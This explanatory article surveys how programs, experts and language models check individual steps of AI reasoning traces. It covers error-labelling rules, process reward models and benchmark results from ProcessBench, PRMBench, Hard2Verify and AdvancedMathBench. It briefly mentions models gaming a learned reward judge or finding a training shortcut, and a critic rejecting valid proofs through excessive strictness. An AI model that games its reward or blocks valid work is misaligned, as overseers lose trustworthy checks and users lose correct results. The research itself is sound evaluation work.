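# Can people, software and language models reliably check the steps of AI reasoning?

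## What it means to check a step of an AI's reasoning

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually writes out intermediate work before it answers a hard question. This text is its reasoning trace, which includes sums, deductions, false starts, lemmas and any proof the model presents. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines such "externalized reasoning" as steps that an observer can inspect, check or reuse, and which would otherwise stay hidden inside the model.

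To check a trace, someone first has to divide it into steps that can be judged one at a time. A step may be a sentence, a paragraph or a lemma. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports that simple rules, such as a break at every sentence or blank line, give steps of uneven size because models format their text differently. For *ProcessBench*, a widely used test of error-finding in mathematics, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a language model divide every solution again before human experts saw it, because splitting at blank lines had left some steps as fragments and others with several arguments.

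A step can be checked by a program, a language model or a person. Programs that do this, called computational checkers, apply fixed rules, and include code interpreters, algebra systems and proof assistants. Language models serve either as critics, which explain their verdicts in words, or as process reward models, which are trained to give each step a number. Human checkers usually have training in the subject. In *TRUST*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) propose an auditing network that combines all three and assigns the hardest steps to human experts. They put the error rates at zero for programs, about 5% for language models and about 30% for human experts. The rate for programs is zero by construction, and a program that applies its rules correctly may still be applying the wrong rules to the problem.

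### A right answer can rest on wrong steps

Checking only the final answer can miss errors in the reasoning. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a hospital case. A 58-year-old man has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. The task is to compute his CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, which estimates stroke risk by adding up points under eight rules. He has hypertension (one point) and diabetes (one point), and no other rule applies, so the correct score is 2 and the recommendation is a blood-thinning drug.

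One trace goes through the eight rules and takes each fact from the notes. The other also arrives at 2, but by odder reasoning. For the rule about patients aged 75 and over, it compares 75 with the man's weight of 85 kg, then with his creatinine (a blood measure of kidney function), and awards no points because 1.4 is less than 75. It skips the rule for ages 65 to 74. It awards the hypertension point because raised creatinine suggests kidney disease, which often goes with high blood pressure, although the notes include his hypertension diagnosis. It also merges the rules on vascular disease and sex into a single judgement.

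None of these four errors changes this patient's score, although Huang and colleagues describe them as cancelling out. The skipped rule would lower a 70-year-old's score by a point, and the bad inference would do the same for a hypertensive patient with normal creatinine. An auditor who compares only final scores would pass both traces.

Zheng and colleagues measured how often mathematical solutions with correct final answers contain wrong steps. Experts with doctoral-level training read such solutions, written by open models from 2024. They found at least one wrong step in 3.5% of solutions to grade-school problems, 18.8% of solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset, and 32.2% and 51.8% of solutions to problems from two olympiad-level sets. Those models are old, and the percentages have probably changed since. The rise with difficulty is the more useful finding, because people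 most want to rely on the answer when the problem is hard.

### Five questions about one step

"Is this step right?" covers several questions, and their answers differ for the flawed stroke-risk trace. The table lists five of these questions alongside the criteria in Lee and Hockenmaier.

| Question | Closest criterion in Lee and Hockenmaier | In the flawed stroke-risk trace |
|---|---|---|
| Is the step true? | Groundedness, where the problem statement contains the fact; otherwise validity | "Hypertension is likely present" agrees with the notes |
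| Does it follow from what came before? | Validity | Zero points for age does not follow from a creatinine of 1.4 |
| Is it sufficiently justified? | Coherence, in part | Kidney disease makes hypertension likelier without establishing it |
| Does it matter to the answer? | Utility | The skipped age rule changes nothing for a man of 58 |
| Did the model rely on it? | None of the four | The text alone cannot settle this |

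The merged rule doesn't fit well anywhere in the table. Both of its facts are true and both contribute zero points, so merging the rules is an error only if the task required evaluating each one separately.

People disagree most about how much justification a step needs. Lee and Hockenmaier describe a step that adds 42 to 16 when nothing earlier has produced the 42. The step is incoherent, but it may be valid if a reader could derive the 42 from the problem. How much a writer may leave out is partly a matter of taste. Two annotation projects, for example, disagreed over whether an explanation must state that a part of something is present in that thing. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a test built on olympiad problems, is strict. Under its rules, "X follows from Y" earns no credit unless the trace has justified Y and applied it properly.

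It is easier for a program to estimate whether a step matters, since it can restart the model from that step many times and count how often the model reaches the known answer. But a useful step isn't necessarily valid, or vice versa. The fifth question concerns faithfulness. Lee and Hockenmaier find that most papers use this word to mean consistency with the problem and the earlier steps, while others use it to mean that the text accurately represents the process inside the model. The fifth question is about the second meaning, which requires experiments on the model to test.

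### Scoring an auditor

Suppose for now that the truth about each step or proof is known. An auditor can then go wrong in two ways, and one number for each describes it. The error catch rate is the share of truly wrong steps, or flawed proofs, that the auditor rejects. The acceptance rate is the share of truly correct steps, or valid proofs, that it accepts. Balanced F1 combines them as a harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the smaller of two numbers:

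balanced F1 = 2 × acceptance rate × catch rate / (acceptance rate + catch rate)

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 888 model-written proofs that experts had already judged, at the level of undergraduate courses and doctoral qualifying exams. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs and rejected 37.9% of the flawed ones. The ordinary average of those two figures is 67.2, but their harmonic mean, called balanced F1, is 2 × 96.4 × 37.9 / (96.4 + 37.9), or 54.4. On that measure, judging each proof by coin toss would score about 50, and accepting every proof would score zero.

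This combination of a high acceptance rate and a low catch rate is over-acceptance. In the same test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting accepted fewer valid proofs (78.9%) but rejected 73.3% of the flawed ones, for a balanced F1 of 76.0. Both results come from difficult proofs, because Kong and colleagues deliberately kept plausible ones on which a screening model gave inconsistent verdicts.

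The share of accepted proofs that are flawed depends on both of these rates and on the share of incoming proofs that are flawed. At the Claude rates, about 39% of accepted proofs are flawed if half of the incoming ones are, and about 7% if one in ten is.

Papers use different names for these measures. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2026) uses the common terms, true negative rate for catching errors and true positive rate for accepting valid proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) treats a flawed proof as the "positive" case, so it calls the rate of catching errors recall. As Pandit and colleagues point out, the "F1" that Zheng and colleagues report is the balanced version, which differs from the usual statistic of that name. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still uses Zheng and colleagues' formula and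 their task, which is to find the first wrong step or declare the whole solution correct.

### Which steps count as wrong

The annotation guidelines of Pandit and colleagues include a two-step trace in which step 1 gives 1 + 1 = 3 and step 2 adds 5 to that result to get 8. The addition in step 2 is correct, but the answer is wrong because it relies on the error in step 1.

Zheng and colleagues regard the status of such a step as ambiguous, so they label only the earliest error. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) goes further and discards everything after the first wrong step. Pandit and colleagues mark step 2 wrong, following olympiad grading, in which only a completely correct solution earns full marks. Two other papers take positions in between. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, Zhao, Yan and colleagues count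 a later step as wrong only if it adds a new error, takes the old one as a factual premise or actively reinforces it. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (2025), Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues use a separate label, so step 1 is a "native" error and step 2 an "accumulation" error.

Whether inherited errors count can greatly change a critic's score, even when it flags the same steps. For example, a ten-step trace might have a miscalculation at step 4, after which steps 5 to 10 use the wrong number correctly. A critic flags only step 4. If only native errors count, it has caught the one error, for a score of 100%. Under the strict rule, which also counts the six later steps, it has caught one of seven errors, or 14%.

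Finding the first error is also harder than judging each step. On the Hard2Verify solutions, GPT-5 had a balanced F1 of 85.8 when it judged every step and 69.7 when it had to name the first wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model at the time, fell from 83.1 to 52.5. Its score rose to 62.8 when Pandit and colleagues instead worked out the first error from its step-by-step verdicts, so part of the drop came from the wording of the request. The same change lowered the scores of some weaker models.

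Kong and colleagues object to first-error labels for a different reason. Model-written proofs often contain a small slip well before the serious mistake, so the label may mark a typo and leave the real gap unrecorded. Their experts therefore read to the end and separate fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones, which a minor correction would fix. This approach is still a poor fit for traces in which a model makes a mistake, notices it and backtracks. Lee and Hockenmaier observe that existing measures give such a step a lower score even though the model has already corrected it.

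An omission may leave no step to mark as wrong, as with the skipped age rule in the stroke-risk trace. According to the Hard2Verify guidelines, no concrete step contains the error when a proof misses a whole case. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) handles this with a written rule that requires an error to be a "concrete, specific mistake", such as an invalid inference, a theorem applied without its hypotheses or a false factual claim. The rule has a separate verdict of incompleteness, which applies only to the answer as a whole, and it distinguishes incompleteness from a local gap in presentation.

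### How errors add up over a trace

A solution is correct only if every step is. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) expresses this as a product of step scores, each 1 if the step is correct and 0 if it is not, so one incorrect step makes the whole solution 0. An auditor that applies the same rule step by step will reject a correct solution if it wrongly flags even one step.

If a checker wrongly flags 5% of correct steps and its mistakes are independent, its chance of clearing a correct trace of n steps is 0.95 to the power n. That is 77% for five steps, 60% for ten and 36% for twenty. To clear 95% of correct twenty-step traces, it would have to flag no more than about one correct step in 390.

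Treating false alarms as independent is a strong assumption, and the Hard2Verify results allow a rough check on it. GPT-5 accepted 94.4% of correct steps, and the solutions averaged 9.3 steps. If its false alarms were independent, it would have accepted about 58% of the fully correct solutions, but it accepted 85.7%. Its false alarms probably cluster in a few solutions, and some fell on correct steps in flawed solutions, which the 85.7% figure excludes. The 36% estimate therefore looks pessimistic for a real checker, though false alarms still add up over the steps of a solution.

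False alarms have the opposite effect on flawed traces, because any flag, even one on the wrong step, is enough to reject the trace. A checker with the same 5% rate of false alarms and no ability to recognise a real error would still reject 62% of twenty-step traces that contain one wrong step. A score based on whole-trace verdicts would count those rejections as catches. Kong and colleagues looked for such lucky catches by having another language model compare each critic's stated reasons with the experts' notes. The average catch rate fell by 12.3 points when only catches with sound reasons counted.

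### Where the "true" labels come from

Calculating any of these rates requires knowing which steps are wrong, and researchers most often rely on a panel of experts for this. Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three annotators and added up to two more until three agreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly for lack of agreement. The discarded solutions were presumably the hardest to judge, so results on the rest may make an auditor look more accurate than it is. The annotators also hesitated so much over unfamiliar problems that the researchers gave them reference solutions, which a referee of a new proof does not have. Expert labeling is also slow. In Hard2Verify, a solution took an average of 90 minutes to grade and 63 to review. Researchers usually report agreement between such experts as kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

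A researcher who plants an error in a correct solution knows exactly where it is and needs far less expert time. Pandit and colleagues criticise this method because planted errors may not resemble the ones models make on their own. An auditor could then do well on the test but badly in practice.

Later corrections to research papers are a source of naturally occurring errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* labels errors in research papers using mistakes that the papers' own authors disclosed. Undisclosed mistakes have no labels, so when a checker finds one, the test counts it as a false alarm. The measured false-alarm rate is therefore an upper bound on the true rate.

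Some labels come from language models. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* used strong models to write both the proofs and the verdicts for one of its test sets, so a score on that set measures agreement with those models. Zhao and colleagues had two models from different developers draft the labels and sent the disagreements to people. Where the models agreed, people checked only a sample of 200 traces, so a mistake that both models made could remain in the traces outside that sample.

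Formal proof gives the most reliable labels, because a proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every inference obeys its rules. But most traces are in ordinary language, and someone must first translate them into a formal language, which Mukherjee and colleagues call challenging. If the translation changes a claim, the proof assistant may correctly accept a proof of something that isn't in the trace.

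## Trained step scorers and what their scores measure

A process reward model starts as an ordinary language model. Researchers usually replace the part that chooses the next word with one that outputs a number after each step, then train the model on traces with labeled steps. The number is the model's estimate of the probability that the step is correct. Good labels are expensive, so much of the research on these scorers is about how to get labels.

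For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) had people label 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions to competition problems. The labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. They stopped at the first wrong step in each solution. Many of the solutions they saw had a wrong final answer but a high rating from the current scorer, so the scorer had missed at least one error in each.

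Lightman and colleagues scored a whole solution by multiplying its step scores, so steps at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.99 give a solution score of 0.85. They mainly used these scores for best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N solutions to a problem and the scorer picks one. On recent school and competition exams in mathematics and science, with 100 solutions per problem, the step-trained scorer picked a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a scorer trained only on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

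Developers also use these scores to steer a search or to reward a model during training. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues against using them in training because a learned judge can be gamed in ways that a programmed check cannot. Best-of-N results don't settle that objection because they depend on final answers, and a scorer can do well on them while rating many wrong steps as correct.

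### Labels from repeated continuations

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the human labellers with a program that has a model, called the "completer", finish the solution several times from each step. The step's soft label is the share of these completions that reach the known answer. Its hard label is 1 if any completion reaches that answer and 0 if none does.

Suppose a problem asks for the cost of tiling a 12-by-15-metre floor at $10 per square metre, and one step gives 12 × 15 = 170. The completer continues from there eight times. In six continuations it recomputes the product, gets 180 and reaches the correct answer of $1,800. In the other two it carries the 170 forward. The wrong step scores 6/8, or 0.75, and its hard label is "correct". Now suppose a step in an olympiad problem factors an equation correctly, but the remaining case analysis is too hard for the completer. All eight continuations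 fail, so the correct step scores 0/8 and both rules label it wrong.

More continuations would not fix this. If the completer succeeds 10% of the time from a wrong step and also from a correct one, each step has a 57% chance of a hard label of "correct" with eight continuations and an 81% chance with sixteen. The extra continuations raise both chances equally because the procedure has no information that could separate the two steps. It measures how likely this completer is to reach the right answer from this point. That likelihood depends on whether the step is correct, but also on the difficulty of the rest of the problem and the completer's skill at noticing mistakes.

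*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction. It calls a model that predicts future success a value model and reserves "process reward model" for one that judges the current step. A scorer trained only on final answers also predicts future success. *AutoPSV* (2024) includes a theorem that such a scorer, if optimally trained, estimates the likelihood that a partial solution will end in a correct answer.

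Several later methods reduce the computation needed for labelling without changing what the labels measure. OmegaPRM, described in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025), finds the first error by binary search, so it runs continuations from only a few steps. If the completer can repair a wrong step, the search will still look too late in the trace. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, skip continuations. They measure how much a step raises the model's own probability of the known answer relative to some wrong ones, which took 84% less time than running continuations. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, take labels from the internal routing of a model made up of many specialised parts. They tested whether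 their scorer improved final answers, so its accuracy on labelled errors is unknown.

### The first tests on labelled errors

ProcessBench, released in December 2024, tested scorers directly on mistakes labelled by experts. Its 3,400 solutions come from twelve open models. Scorers must find the first wrong step, so rejecting a flawed solution without correctly locating that step doesn't count as catching the mistake.

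The scorers Zheng and colleagues tested did poorly. Math-Shepherd's own scorer averaged a balanced F1 of 31.5, and the best of the other existing scorers, Skywork-PRM-7B, averaged 42.1. A scorer they trained on Lightman's human labels reached 56.5. General language models did better when asked to find the error. GPT-4o scored 61.9, and o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, scored 87.9.

Every model scored lower on harder problems, some far more than others. From grade-school problems to the hardest olympiad set, Skywork-PRM-7B's score fell from 70.8 to 21.0 and o1-mini's from 93.2 to 82.4. The experts also agreed less readily on the harder sets. On the hardest set, Skywork-PRM-7B located 14.0% of first errors and accepted only 41.9% of correct solutions, so a different cut-off between "correct" and "wrong" could not have given it a good score.

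Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the labels were the cause. They labelled the steps of 860,000 solutions twice, once by running continuations and once by asking a large language model to judge each step. They trained one scorer on each set of labels and a third on about 264,000 human-labelled samples from Lightman's project. On ProcessBench, the scorer trained on continuation labels got a balanced F1 of 40.1, the one trained on the model's judgements got 46.5, and the one trained on human labels got 56.5. The first two scorers differ only in their labels, but the third was also trained on different solutions, so its higher score may partly reflect that difference.

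The pattern of mistakes fits the 0/8 example. On one of the two olympiad-level sets, the scorer trained on continuations accepted 41.3% of correct solutions, while the one trained on a model's judgements accepted 97.1%. On grade-school problems, where a completer can usually finish from a correct step, the continuation labels gave the best results of the three. But a completer's poor chances of finishing probably don't explain all the mistakes. A scorer trained on Math-Shepherd's published labels accepted 93.8% of correct solutions on the same olympiad set but located only 7.4% of errors.

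The ranking reversed in best-of-8 selection, where the scorer trained on continuation labels came first and the one trained on human labels came last. The gap was only one point, and picking the most common answer beat all three scorers. Still, the reversal shows that selection results are a poor guide to how well a scorer finds errors. For a scorer that estimates whether a solution will reach the right answer, the hardest cases are solutions that reach it despite a wrong step. ProcessBench has 521 of these, and Math-Shepherd's scorer found the error in about 14% of them.

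Zhang and colleagues got much better results by keeping a solution only if the labels from continuations and from the judging model marked the same step as the first error. Their largest scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, reached 78.3 on ProcessBench and found about 66% of the errors in solutions with right final answers. Training scorers without good step labels has remained difficult in later work. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, a scorer trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels had a very low F1 on ProcessBench.

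### Which errors the scorers missed

*PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, January 2025) tests which kinds of error scorers miss. GPT-4o rewrote correct solutions from Lightman's collection to include a particular fault, such as a contradiction between steps, a missing condition or a confidently stated false claim. The test has 6,216 cases and more than 83,000 labelled steps. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and found the changes correct in over 92% of those.

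The score combines the F1 for correct steps with the F1 for wrong ones, and random guessing scores 50. People scored 83.8. The best model tested in full, an experimental Gemini 2.0 reasoning model, scored 68.8. The fourteen open scorers averaged 57.7 overall. Their average varied by type of error: 64.2 on overconfident false claims, 54.4 on missing conditions, 52.9 on circular reasoning and 50.5 on redundant steps.

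The result for redundancy is less worrying than the result for missing conditions. A redundant step can be true, and many scorers have learned to accept such steps. For instance, when Zheng and colleagues trained a scorer on Lightman's labels, they counted steps labelled neutral as correct. A proof that omits a necessary assumption, however, is wrong by most standards.

Many scorers also accepted too many wrong steps. RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B, trained with roughly the Math-Shepherd method, accepted 95% of correct steps but caught only 13% of wrong ones. The open scorers averaged 95.3 on a category made up only of correct alternative solutions, where a scorer can do that well by approving everything. Song and colleagues also compared seven scorers' results with how well they picked the best of eight answers, and found essentially no correlation.

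Making a scorer stricter can also make it reject more correct work. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) trained a scorer in stages to pass fewer wrong steps. After two stages, its catch rate on one olympiad-level set in ProcessBench rose from 54.6% to 58.9%, but its acceptance rate fell from 85.5% to 75.5%, and its balanced F1 barely changed.

### Scorers that reason before they judge

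The scorers described so far give a number immediately after reading a step. ThinkPRM, from *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), writes out a check first. In one example, a solution claims that cutting a small cube from the corner of a block leaves the surface area unchanged. ThinkPRM writes that the cut removes three exposed faces and creates three new ones before it marks the claim as correct.

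To train ThinkPRM, its developers had an existing reasoning model write many step-by-step checks of solutions and kept 1,000 whose verdicts matched the human labels at every step. Those checks use about 8,000 step labels. On ProcessBench, ThinkPRM scored up to 8 points higher than an ordinary scorer built on the same base model and trained on 712,000 labels. Before this training, the same kind of model often repeated itself, ran out of space or solved the problem from scratch without judging the solution. Changing a few words of the instruction could also move its score by 3 or 4 points.

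*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the scorer the rest of the trace as well as its own verdicts on earlier steps. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues argue that a scorer reading only up to the current step mistakes useful detours for errors. In their analysis, adding the later steps cut the share of cases with a misplaced first error from 37.6% to 15.7%. This helps with traces that backtrack, but it may also bring back some of the confusion between whether a step is correct and whether it is likely to lead to a correct answer. A wrong step that the trace later repairs can look like a useful detour.

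### Scorers that estimate their own reliability

Six successes in eight continuations is a noisy estimate. The true rate could easily be 60% or 85%, but an ordinary scorer learns 0.75 as if it were exact. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, train a scorer called BetaPRM to output two numbers. One, μ, is the predicted chance of success. The other, κ, expresses how firmly the scorer holds that prediction. Together they define a bell-like curve over possible success rates, known as a Beta distribution, with this standard deviation:

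σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

When μ is 0.75, σ is 0.22 for a κ of 3 and 0.06 for a κ of 47. The scorer is trained to assign high probability to the observed count, such as 12 successes in 16 continuations. Training penalizes a confident prediction far from the count more than a vague one.

BetaPRM improved best-of-16 selection by 1.3 to 3.4 points on average, depending on the base model. It also reduced the amount of generated text by up to a third by stopping early when one solution was reliably ahead. Li and colleagues report only that BetaPRM preserved the ordinary scorer's ability to find wrong steps. This is about what one would expect, because κ describes confidence in the prospect of reaching a correct answer. If the completer reliably repairs the floor-tiling mistake, BetaPRM should give the wrong step a high score with high confidence. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and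 Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) does report more accurate step verdicts from a related design, on nearly 27,000 human-labelled steps of reasoning about images.

### Training from outcomes alone

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, train a step checker without step labels. Their model reads a solution, writes a check, labels each step and then predicts whether the final answer is right. The reward is 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of its step labels. But a check that finds the real error is more likely to lead to a correct prediction, so training should favour careful checks.

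Training on 3,200 solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2. GPT-5.4 scored 79.4 and Claude 4.7 Opus 79.3, both without special training, and o1-mini scored highest at 87.9. Writing out the reasoning seems essential. When Fan and colleagues trained a related model to output only labels, its step verdicts improved by 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 when it also wrote its reasoning. Two earlier outcome-trained methods, which also score without written reasoning, reached only 45.3 and 41.5 with about sixty times as much data.

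They support the result with an inequality from information theory:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information that the written check Z carries about the true step labels Y, beyond what the model has already encoded in R before it starts writing. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the outcome D given R. The second term approaches zero as the model's error rate on outcomes, P_e, approaches zero. The third is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if we knew which steps were correct. The check must contain information about the steps if the outcome is hard to guess from R, the model predicts it well, and the steps largely determine it.

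The last condition is the doubtful one. In ProcessBench's hardest set, 259 of the 759 flawed solutions still reach the right answer, so a wrong step does not reliably predict a wrong answer. The trained model nevertheless scored 80.0 on that set, which suggests that the method can work when the condition holds only loosely. The method failed with an older 7-billion-parameter model, which kept getting better at predicting outcomes while its step verdicts improved at first and then got worse, apparently because it had found a shortcut. Gains were also smaller on tasks in which a model uses tools over many turns, perhaps because such tasks often fail because of something the model didn't do. The best of three models improved from 43.7% to 49.1% at finding the first error in these tasks.

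### Planted and natural errors

Many models have been tested on both PRMBench and ProcessBench, which gives some evidence on whether skill at finding planted errors carries over to natural ones. The table lists some of these models, including GenPRM-7B, an earlier scorer that reasons in words. The two tests use different formulas to calculate scores, so only the order of the models and the gaps within a column are comparable.

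| Model | PRMBench (planted) | ProcessBench (natural) |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 47.0 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 65.1 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 65.5 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 66.8 | 61.9 |
| GenPRM-7B | 67.4 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 68.2 | 78.3 |
| o1-mini, prompted (394 PRMBench cases) | 68.8 | 87.9 |
| GPRM-4B | 73.9 | 74.3 |
| GPRM-14B | 74.6 | 75.8 |

Models rank in broadly the same order on PRMBench, which uses planted errors, and ProcessBench, which uses natural ones. Across eleven models from 2023 to early 2025 with scores on both tests, the rank correlation is about 0.89. But the gaps between models can differ widely from one test to the other. Skywork-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B are almost level on PRMBench and 31 points apart on ProcessBench. ProcessBench's harder problems explain only part of that difference, because the two models are still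 24 points apart on its MATH problems, which come from the same source as PRMBench's.

The first stage of GPRM's training used deliberately injected errors. Its 4-billion-parameter version beats GenPRM-7B by 6.5 points on PRMBench's planted errors but only matches it on natural ones. The second stage drew on Lightman's collection, which also supplied PRMBench's solutions, so familiarity may explain part of the advantage. Whatever the cause, a gain on PRMBench is weak evidence that a scorer will find more of the mistakes that models make unprompted.

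A high score on natural errors doesn't always carry over to another benchmark either. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, where all the problems have known answers, but only 37.3 on the newer olympiad solutions in Hard2Verify.

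## Language models as critics of competition and university proofs

Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify to test critics on the hardest mathematics that leading models were writing in 2025. They took 80 problems from ten recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve them. The final set has 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. Nearly four in five solutions answer open-ended problems, so a critic can't rely on recognising a final answer. Fifty-two annotators, 35 of them with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, spent more than 500 hours on the labels, including three rounds of review. The annotators could consult the official solutions, but the critics were given only the problem and the solution to check.

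The annotators marked 1,080 steps correct and 780 wrong. Many solutions contained both kinds. For example, more than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout. The table shows how seven of the 29 auditors in the test judged individual steps.

| Critic | Correct steps accepted (%) | Wrong steps caught (%) | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 85.8 |
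| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2 | 78.6 | 83.1 |
| o3 | 95.1 | 62.3 | 75.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5 | 61.7 | 74.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 43.7 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2 | 14.1 | 24.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4 | 10.1 | 18.4 |

All the critics accept most of the correct steps, so they differ almost entirely in how many wrong steps they reject. Llama-3.3-70B passed about 95% of all steps, while the experts passed 58%.

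The strict rule on inherited errors could account for some of this. The published rates imply that 158 of the 200 solutions are flawed, with about five wrong steps each, and many of those steps may only carry an earlier mistake forward. A critic that doesn't apply the rule would miss them. But the rule doesn't explain all of the misses, because a critic needs to flag only one step to reject a solution, and GPT-4.1 still rejected just 20% of the flawed solutions and Llama-3.3-70B 16%.

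GPT-5 has a different weakness, which is locating the first error. When it judges each step, it rejects 94% of the flawed solutions, but the first step it flags is the true first error in only about 68% of them. In roughly a quarter of the flawed solutions, it therefore detects that there is an error but misplaces the first one. Its balanced F1 for finding the first error is 75.7 when Pandit and colleagues calculate it from the step verdicts and 69.7 when the prompt asks for the first error directly.

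One of the missed errors comes from a problem on the 2023 IMO shortlist. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equation held at a single input, then treated it as true for every input and matched the coefficients on the two sides. That inference is invalid in general. For example, x² + 1 and 2x both equal 2 when x is 1, but they are different polynomials. The annotators caught the mistake, but Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted the step without mentioning the gap. It also accepted a step in which Claude Sonnet 4 split a number into a whole part and a remainder but dealt only with odd whole parts. A critic that checks only the algebra on the page can miss both errors, because each step's conclusion covers more cases than its argument does.

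### University proofs

AdvancedMathBench, from July 2026, uses university-level problems instead of olympiad problems. Kong and colleagues collected problems from examinations, textbooks and a student contest, had several models write proofs, and asked experts with doctoral-level training to judge them. Each critic reads the whole proof, gives a verdict and explains it. The table shows results for nine of the critics on the 888 proofs. Its last column gives a stricter score that also takes the critic's reasons into account.

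| Critic | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Flawed proofs rejected (%) | Balanced F1 | Balanced F1, reasons scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 78.9 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.8 | 63.1 | 70.9 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5 | 55.2 | 68.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9 | 65.0 | 65.9 | 57.7 |
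| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 38.7 | 55.0 | 47.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 54.4 | 51.0 |

Weak models are no longer the only ones that accept too many flawed proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 has the lowest catch rate in the table, yet it ranked second at writing undergraduate proofs in the same study. GPT-5.5 sometimes rejects valid proofs. Kong and colleagues reviewed 95 such rejections and attributed 94 to excessive strictness, such as objecting to the omission of a routine derivation.

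Most of the flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted had gaps in their arguments. Of 112 such proofs, 51 contained an unjustified logical leap and 14 were incomplete. Only 15 contained a calculation error.

Telling a model to grade proofs more strictly doesn't necessarily make its grades more accurate. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes a grading procedure that cut false acceptances of written proofs by a factor of up to 2.5 with a model called Luna-6, but false rejections rose and overall agreement with human graders did not improve.

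### Rejecting a proof for the right reason

The stricter score gives a critic less credit for rejecting a flawed proof for the wrong reasons. The model gpt-oss-120b assigned it by comparing each critic's reasons with the experts' notes. For a flawed proof, a critic earns a full point if it finds every error that matters, and 0.75 if it finds the fatal error but misses lesser ones or adds a few minor false alarms. It earns half a point if it rejects the proof on poor grounds, and nothing if it accepts the proof. The model's comparisons agreed with experts' own assessments 96.7% of the time.

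One of the proofs is meant to show that, among all curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. It derives that a curve with the shortest perimeter would have to be a circle, and concludes that the circle is the shortest. The experts marked this conclusion as a fatal error because the proof never shows that a shortest curve exists. They also noted a mixed-up sign convention in an earlier step, which is easy to fix. A critic that rejected the proof only because of the sign convention would get full credit on the ordinary score but half a point on the stricter one.

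Every critic does worse on the stricter score. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the best balanced F1, at 65.1, and GPT-5.5's credit on flawed proofs falls from 73.3 to 55.1. Because a badly reasoned rejection still earns half a point, the share of rejections with flawed reasons must be larger than the drop suggests. GPT-5.5 earned about 0.75 points for each flawed proof it rejected. Claude Opus 4.8 objected much less often but earned about 0.92 points per rejection, so it was usually right about the problem when it did object. This makes it more useful for repairing proofs than its balanced F1 suggests.

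### What the university rates describe

These percentages describe hard-to-judge proofs rather than ordinary ones, because Kong and colleagues kept only proofs on which their screening model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, gave inconsistent verdicts. That removed obviously valid proofs and obvious blunders, so most critics would probably have higher acceptance and catch rates on an unfiltered set, though it's hard to say how much higher. The rates are more useful for comparing critics on difficult cases, but even there a different screening model might have kept proofs that are hard for different critics.

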